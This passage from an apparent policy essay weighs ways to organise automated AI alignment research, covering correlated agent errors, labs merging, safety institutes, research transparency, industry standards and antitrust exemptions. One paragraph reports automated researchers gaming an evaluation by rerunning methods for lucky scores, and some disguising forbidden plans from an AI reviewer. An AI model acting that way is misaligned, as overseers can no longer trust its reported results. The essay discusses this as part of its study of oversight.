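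In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could fail even if no model attempted sabotage. Agents could produce a safety assessment that looked convincing but was catastrophically wrong, because many of the tasks behind it are hard for people to supervise. A developer might then unknowingly release a misaligned model.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that developers can eventually measure capabilities by something fairly objective, such as revenue, while measuring alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from a failure of alignment. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate, no matter how much effort goes into automating alignment. If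 so, giving both the same number of agents would let capabilities research advance faster than alignment research.

### How many opinions are a thousand copies worth?

A developer with too few human reviewers could have more AI agents check the work, but this helps less than it seems to if the agents all make the same mistakes.

Suppose a thousand copies of a model each estimate how likely a training method is to fail, and the developer takes the average. If r is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average of n estimates is as accurate as this many independent ones:

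n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand copies of an AI system are equivalent to about ten independent opinions if the correlation between them is 0.1, and to two if it is 0.5. At 0.5, adding another million copies would hardly change that number.

Using several model families helps only if errors are less correlated between families than between copies within a family. The table is for a thousand agents split equally among families, with an assumed error correlation of 0.5 within each family.

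| Correlation between families | One family | Two families | Four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 opinions | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 opinions | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 opinions | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These correlations are only illustrative, and no one has published figures for alignment research. The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards (349 models on one, 71 on the other). It looked at errors because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. The errors were substantially correlated, and more so among more accurate models. If the same is true of research, using several model families will provide less protection as models improve.

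Automated researchers in the two Anthropic experiments tended to propose similar ideas. When they weren't assigned directions, the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment quickly settled on a few approaches. In the later experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one influential paper. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. Models from another company were trained on much of the same literature and might have settled on the same methods.

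This didn't obviously harm the results. Chen and colleagues found no sign that agents which explored a wider range of ideas scored better. When the team forced some agents to propose more novel methods, those methods did much better than the usual ones in a behavioral test for power seeking but worse in one for sycophancy.

A benchmark can expose a bad idea even if every AI agent rates it highly. Conceptual work has no such test, so errors the agents share are most dangerous there, and people also find that work the hardest to judge.

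Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to invent the methods and to check for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a lucky score. Some agents had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The true rate could be higher if the model tends to overlook tricks that another copy of it would think of.

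### One large effort or several models?

The argument for pooling is that a leader with most of the compute could decide to use it for alignment. If a merged developer raised the share of research compute used for safety from 6%, Anthropic's share, to 60%, it could have ten times as many automated alignment researchers almost immediately. A company with close competitors would be reluctant to do this, because those competitors would use their own agents to get ahead. The merged developer could also use the best available model for every alignment project. Over seven months, agents at OpenAI became twice as likely to finish a two-to-four-hour task, so even a fairly short technical lead can make a large difference.

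OpenAI has shown how quickly compute can move. In the week after it tightened security for its Astra models in August 2026, their share of the chips used for reinforcement learning experiments fell by 59%. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, and nobody needed to hire or retrain a research team. But this happened by default, which suggests that a merged organization would turn its agents toward alignment only if its leaders made that an explicit priority.

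Keeping several developers would let each use its own model to check the others' research. A different model might notice a flaw that every copy of the first had missed, and it would be less likely to share a hidden goal with those copies. Such checks could be especially important when one model trains its successor, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the Anthropic experiment, because the successor might inherit an undetected fault.

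Separate ownership currently provides less of this checking than it could. Anthropic used Claude to check Claude, and a plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to repeat their stress tests of each other's models fell through. A rival's model also can't examine research that a company keeps secret.

For problems that a good benchmark can measure, the evidence favors concentrating compute and the best agents. Current experiments produced useful methods with one model family, and a hidden test exposed some of the weak methods. For research that depends on judgment, using several model families is more valuable, provided their errors differ. A developer that used all its compute on one model's alignment ideas could quickly become confident in the wrong answer.

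A merged project could keep several model families. At the prices assumed earlier, a second training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, but the experiments and staff needed to develop another competitive model would cost much more. Models trained on the same data with the same methods would probably share many errors, so the project would also have to keep their research teams separate, as CERN does with ATLAS and CMS.

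## Could the gains be had without a merger?

The more a merged organization does to keep its teams and models separate, the less it gains by merging. The alternative is to leave the developers separate and give alignment researchers whatever they lack, whether other labs' results, access to models, or compute. People have proposed doing this by creating a new safety institute, opening AI research to the public, making agreements between companies, and sharing machines or models.

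Labs may not need to share much more to match a merger. In the earlier example of four labs with 100 researchers each and a λ of 0.5, a merged lab makes 20 units of progress. If each separate lab can use 20% of what each of the others finds, it has 16 units, so a merger would help. An agreement that raised that share to 40% would give each lab 22 units, and merging would then leave them with less. As before, this assumes that crowding happens inside organizations, not across the whole field.

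### A separate safety institute

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have a lot of compute, its own engineers, and agreements with leading developers to study their models. Miles Brundage, who now favors a merger, helped write the proposal while working at OpenAI.

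The institute would bring together enough people and machines for experiments that no university can afford. Ho and colleagues hoped its prestige would also attract talented people who would otherwise work on something else. It would publish its safety findings. The companies would keep their own teams, so the field would gain an independent group instead of losing several. The institute would reduce duplication less than a merger would, since those teams could keep repeating one another's unpublished work.

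Ho and colleagues raised two objections to their own idea. One is that the institute might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can learn how frontier models are built and influence what developers do. They suggested dual appointments or advisory roles so that researchers could work at both.

Growth in the field makes staffing an institute less of a problem than it was in 2023. At 21% a year, McAleese's figure of 604 technical researchers would rise to about 884 in two years. An institute could hire 100 people by taking a little over a third of the newcomers. It would still need experienced people to lead them, the people a company would miss most. Dual appointments would help, but company lawyers would probably limit what a researcher could tell colleagues at the institute.

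The other objection is that developers might refuse access to their models. Someone with a model's weights could copy them, and someone who can only query the model could train an imitation on its answers. Staff might also learn enough about a model's design to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues proposed restricting who could join, dividing sensitive information among the staff, and giving each project only the access it needs. Testers can often work with queries alone, and interpretability researchers don't necessarily need the newest model's weights.

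Dividing up information would weaken one of the institute's main attractions, which was that researchers could talk freely. But the point about older models has become stronger. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities in mid-2026. Interpretability researchers can therefore study fairly recent models without anyone's permission. They would still need a developer's help to investigate a fault that appears only in the newest models, or to change how a company trains its next model.

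The UK institute is the closest existing example. It grew out of a government taskforce that Ho and colleagues had mentioned as a possible starting point. It tests some frontier models before their release, and companies sometimes give it much more access than customers get. In 2025 OpenAI gave it versions of models with some safeguards removed, and let it read the written reasoning of a program that monitors for misuse. That December, Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models and data for joint safety research. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the institute's findings could end them.

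The institute also pays for research elsewhere. Its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also get cloud computing. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including a contribution from OpenAI. Grants like these support many independent projects without moving anyone to a new employer. But the entire fund is worth about $36 million, enough for only one of the $28 million training comparisons described earlier.

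### Opening the research to everyone

The AI Futures Project went much further in July 2026 with Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. The plan relies on what the group calls "total research transparency." As Planned Obsolescence explains it, anyone could see almost anything a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment those researchers can run.

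Companies would still own their data centers but would do their research in special ones that record all activity. Code, experimental results and AI agents' written reasoning would go into a database. Anyone could request information from it, and every answer would become public. A second, closed database would hold model weights, records of models' internal activity and some training data. Outsiders could buy compute in these data centers, for example to test a half-trained model.

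To prevent theft of the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research center to about one megabyte a second. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief would need about 12 days to copy them using the whole connection, or about three years using only 1% of it to avoid detection.

This would give alignment research most of the benefits of a merger and extend them to people outside the companies. The 519 technical researchers whom McAleese counts outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could also study the newest models and learn from the companies' failed experiments. They wouldn't have to justify each question in advance, as METR had to. On the same assumptions as before, four labs that share everything make twice as much progress as a merged lab.

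The closed database might disappoint interpretability researchers, however, because nobody could look at it directly, including the company's own staff. A researcher could run an analysis inside the data center and receive the results, but couldn't browse a model's raw internal activity for something unexpected. Outsiders would also have to pay for their experiments, and a university team with a budget of $100,000 couldn't afford to repeat a $28 million comparison.

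Methods for making AI more capable would spread along with the alignment results. The AI Futures Project considered more secure versions of the plan and guessed very roughly how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Version | Who could see the research | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and US and Chinese auditors inside a secure site; the public gets edited reports | 47% |
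| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site and can't send information out | 14% |

By these figures, filtered transparency would reduce leaks by less than a third and keep most alignment researchers from seeing the details. Researchers would still remember what they had learned after leaving the site. Algorithmic security would prevent most leaks, but it would affect outside alignment researchers much as a classified merger would.

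The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret AI projects. It would also have the United States and China agree to limit the development of new algorithms, so that there would be less to leak. Without such an agreement, companies that opened their research could help rivals build more capable models sooner, leaving less time for alignment.

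Openness might also discourage some useful experiments. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company might avoid looking for misbehavior in its models if it couldn't keep embarrassing results private. Outsiders with access to the models could run many of those experiments themselves, which would reduce the loss.

Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but admits that governments would have to force powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It expects a more limited system in which outside auditors, some working inside the companies, see more than they do today. That would help people check safety claims, but wouldn't give hundreds of alignment researchers the means to run their own experiments.

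### Agreements between the companies

Companies can agree on how to test models and report problems, or they can share their research findings. The cooperation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to discuss in 2026 is mostly about testing and reporting. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

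*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body based on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body, whose name is still tentative, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

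Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety organization, but many details are undecided. The planners disagree about whether it should test models itself, 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of a report by The Information. The US Commerce Department already has a center that does some of this testing, but some planners doubt that it has enough resources. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably not face the first round of assessments. Critics worry that the largest companies could write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

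Common standards could still help alignment researchers. If every company reported incidents in the same way, researchers would more easily notice that the same failure had occurred in three models. The companies could also share the work of designing tests. But Google could meet all these standards without telling OpenAI how it had fixed a problem, or which fixes had failed.

The standards body might also make outside checks less independent. According to 李, the planners listed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser, although they hadn't approached everyone on the list. A body the companies created could end up deciding who is qualified to audit them, with advice from the people who now do some of the auditing.

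Companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller developers don't belong to it. Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" when discussing distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's outputs. They had discussed how to recognize distillation but not how to stop it.

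The distillation example is discouraging, although it concerns security rather than alignment. American developers all lose money when a Chinese competitor copies their models, so they had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, but they still held back. They have less to gain commercially from sharing alignment research, and sharing it may give a competitor an advantage.

#### Is antitrust law the obstacle?

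Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors because such agreements can raise prices or reduce competition. According to Just Security, companies can probably already share some safety information legally. Promising each other to delay their next models is riskier, because a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict output. Public safety has not been a very successful defense in such cases. A company could therefore have good legal reasons to avoid a joint pause, but much weaker ones to avoid sharing an alignment method.

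Uncertainty can prevent even legal cooperation. An analysis in Lawfare argues that cautious companies may stay away from a project because they think regulators might object. If a researcher needs a lawyer's approval before every technical conversation with a competitor, many of those conversations won't happen. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors in late 2024. They began asking for advice on new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket. A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

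In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a possible example of antitrust worries discouraging such work on unreleased models. However, the companies also had commercial reasons to keep their next products from a rival, so the example doesn't show how much the law mattered.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the three companies could coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver, and compared this to safety cooperation between airlines, Claims Journal reported. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

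AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" refers to the administration's suspicion that the companies want protection from competition. Lehane's view is compatible with the request if he was thinking mainly of standards and information, because a joint slowdown is legally riskier. But if he is right about information, the companies could share much more alignment research now, and an exemption might change little.

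#### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption on July 23. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance to reduce certain AI risks. These include weapons development, theft by hostile countries and, most relevant to alignment, AI behavior that makes it much harder for people to monitor a system or shut it down.

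"Assistance" covers software, hardware, data and personnel, so two companies could lend each other researchers or chips for a joint project on deceptive models. This would be close to a small, temporary merger of their alignment teams. They wouldn't need the government's approval, but they would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying a model together.

The exemption might not cover some of the most useful alignment research, though. The companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the activity could serve another purpose. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what they received. Work on a method that makes a model both more honest and more useful to customers, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, could easily fail to qualify. In a lawsuit, the companies would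 have to prove that they qualified, so their lawyers would still want to review each exchange.

This kind of law has a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that competitors could share information about cyberattacks, and Congress added legal protection 20 months later. According to an article in Just Security, the law made companies' position much clearer, even if it didn't greatly change what was legal. People who helped develop the Banks–Schiff proposal wrote the article, so it isn't a neutral source, but the precedent suggests a fairly small legal change can help when companies already want to cooperate.

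The bill's prospects are uncertain. Claims Journal reported on September 15 that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption in the defense bill before later negotiations, which left it unclear whether the final text would include the exemption.

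### Shared machines or a shared model

A public body or a group of funders could buy compute and let independent alignment teams apply to use it. Researchers would stay with their current employers and choose their own projects.

Moving compute between teams could capture the whole gain from correcting a mismatch between people and chips. In the earlier example of two mismatched teams, pooling everything raised progress from 60 units to 100 under Greenblatt's formula. The teams would also produce 100 if they moved only the compute, giving 90 units of compute to the team with 90 researchers and 10 to the team with 10, and nobody would need a new manager.

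The difficulty is how much money this would take. McAleese counts about 460 technical researchers at universities, nonprofits and startups. A fund of $100 million a year would give each of them about $217,000, enough to rent 12 chips all year at $2 an hour. The same money would instead keep just over one AI agent per person running day and night, at the price of Anthropic's first experiment with automated researchers. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research may already use about $1.2 billion of compute a year.

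An equal division would also leave nobody able to run a large experiment. The fund could instead spend $56 million on two $28 million comparisons and give each researcher about $96,000 from the remaining $44 million. If a single committee chose the two experiments, it might always favor the same fashionable method, but it would control only part of the money, and teams it rejected could continue their work on a smaller scale.

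Shared compute wouldn't give these teams access to a company's models, so they would mostly study open-weight ones. It would work best alongside an institute or an agreement that gave the same researchers access to frontier models. The institute's access would also be more useful with compute, since researchers who find a possible fault need to retrain the model to discover the fault's cause.

Hadshar and Davidson also raise the possibility of sharing a model. A central project would do only the pretraining, and separate companies would each finish the training in their own way. If four developers each spend $140 million on a pretraining run of 10^26 operations, replacing the four runs with one would save $420 million, enough for 15 of the $28 million comparisons. The companies might instead spend the savings on making their models more capable.

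Alignment teams could compare results much more easily if they all started from the same model. When two methods gave different results, researchers would know that differences in pretraining weren't the cause. They could also share interpretability tools with less adjustment and have a better chance of testing a rival's method the way its inventors used it. Companies would still compete in the later stages of training, where developers do much of the work of making models honest and helpful.

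The disadvantage is that a fault in the shared model could reach every company's products, which would make it more likely that all their alignment methods failed together. In the earlier example of four labs that each have a 20% chance of success, suppose their results are tied 30% of the time now and would be tied 60% of the time with a common model. The chance that at least one succeeds would fall from 47% to 36%. That is below the 40% chance for a merged lab that put everyone on one approach, so the separate teams would have lost their advantage.

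Sharing pretraining would also be harder to arrange than sharing chips. The companies would have to agree on training data, security and a schedule, and each would give up one of its main ways of competing. Antitrust authorities would have more reason to object to this than to a joint safety test. It would be easier for a public project to pretrain one model specifically for alignment research and release its data and checkpoints to approved teams. Companies could keep their own models, which would preserve some variety, but researchers would have to check whether findings from the public model applied to the companies' models.

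### How the arrangements compare

The table assumes that each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend. "Overhead" includes legal and security reviews as well as management time.

| Arrangement | Duplicated work | Access to frontier models | Overhead | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Falls if managers notice the overlap | Full for members, but outsiders could lose what they have | High, especially during the transition | Low unless the founders protect rival teams |
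| Safety institute | Changes little inside companies | Good for testing, but companies can withdraw it | Moderate | Adds a strong outside group |
| Total research transparency | Falls sharply because failed experiments become public | Very broad, though nobody can view the weights directly | Low for researchers, high for companies and inspectors | High, though everyone hears the same results at once |
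| Common safety standards | Falls for tests and reports | Changes little | Low to moderate | Teams stay separate but may rely on the same tests |
| Research sharing between companies | Falls where companies are willing to share | Better for members only | Moderate because of legal reviews | Fairly high, since each company keeps its own managers |
| Shared compute | Changes little | Mostly limited to open-weight models | Low | High if several groups choose the projects |
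| Shared pretrained model | Falls for pretraining and some research tools | Good for teams allowed to use the shared model | Moderate to high | Separate teams, but a common source of error |
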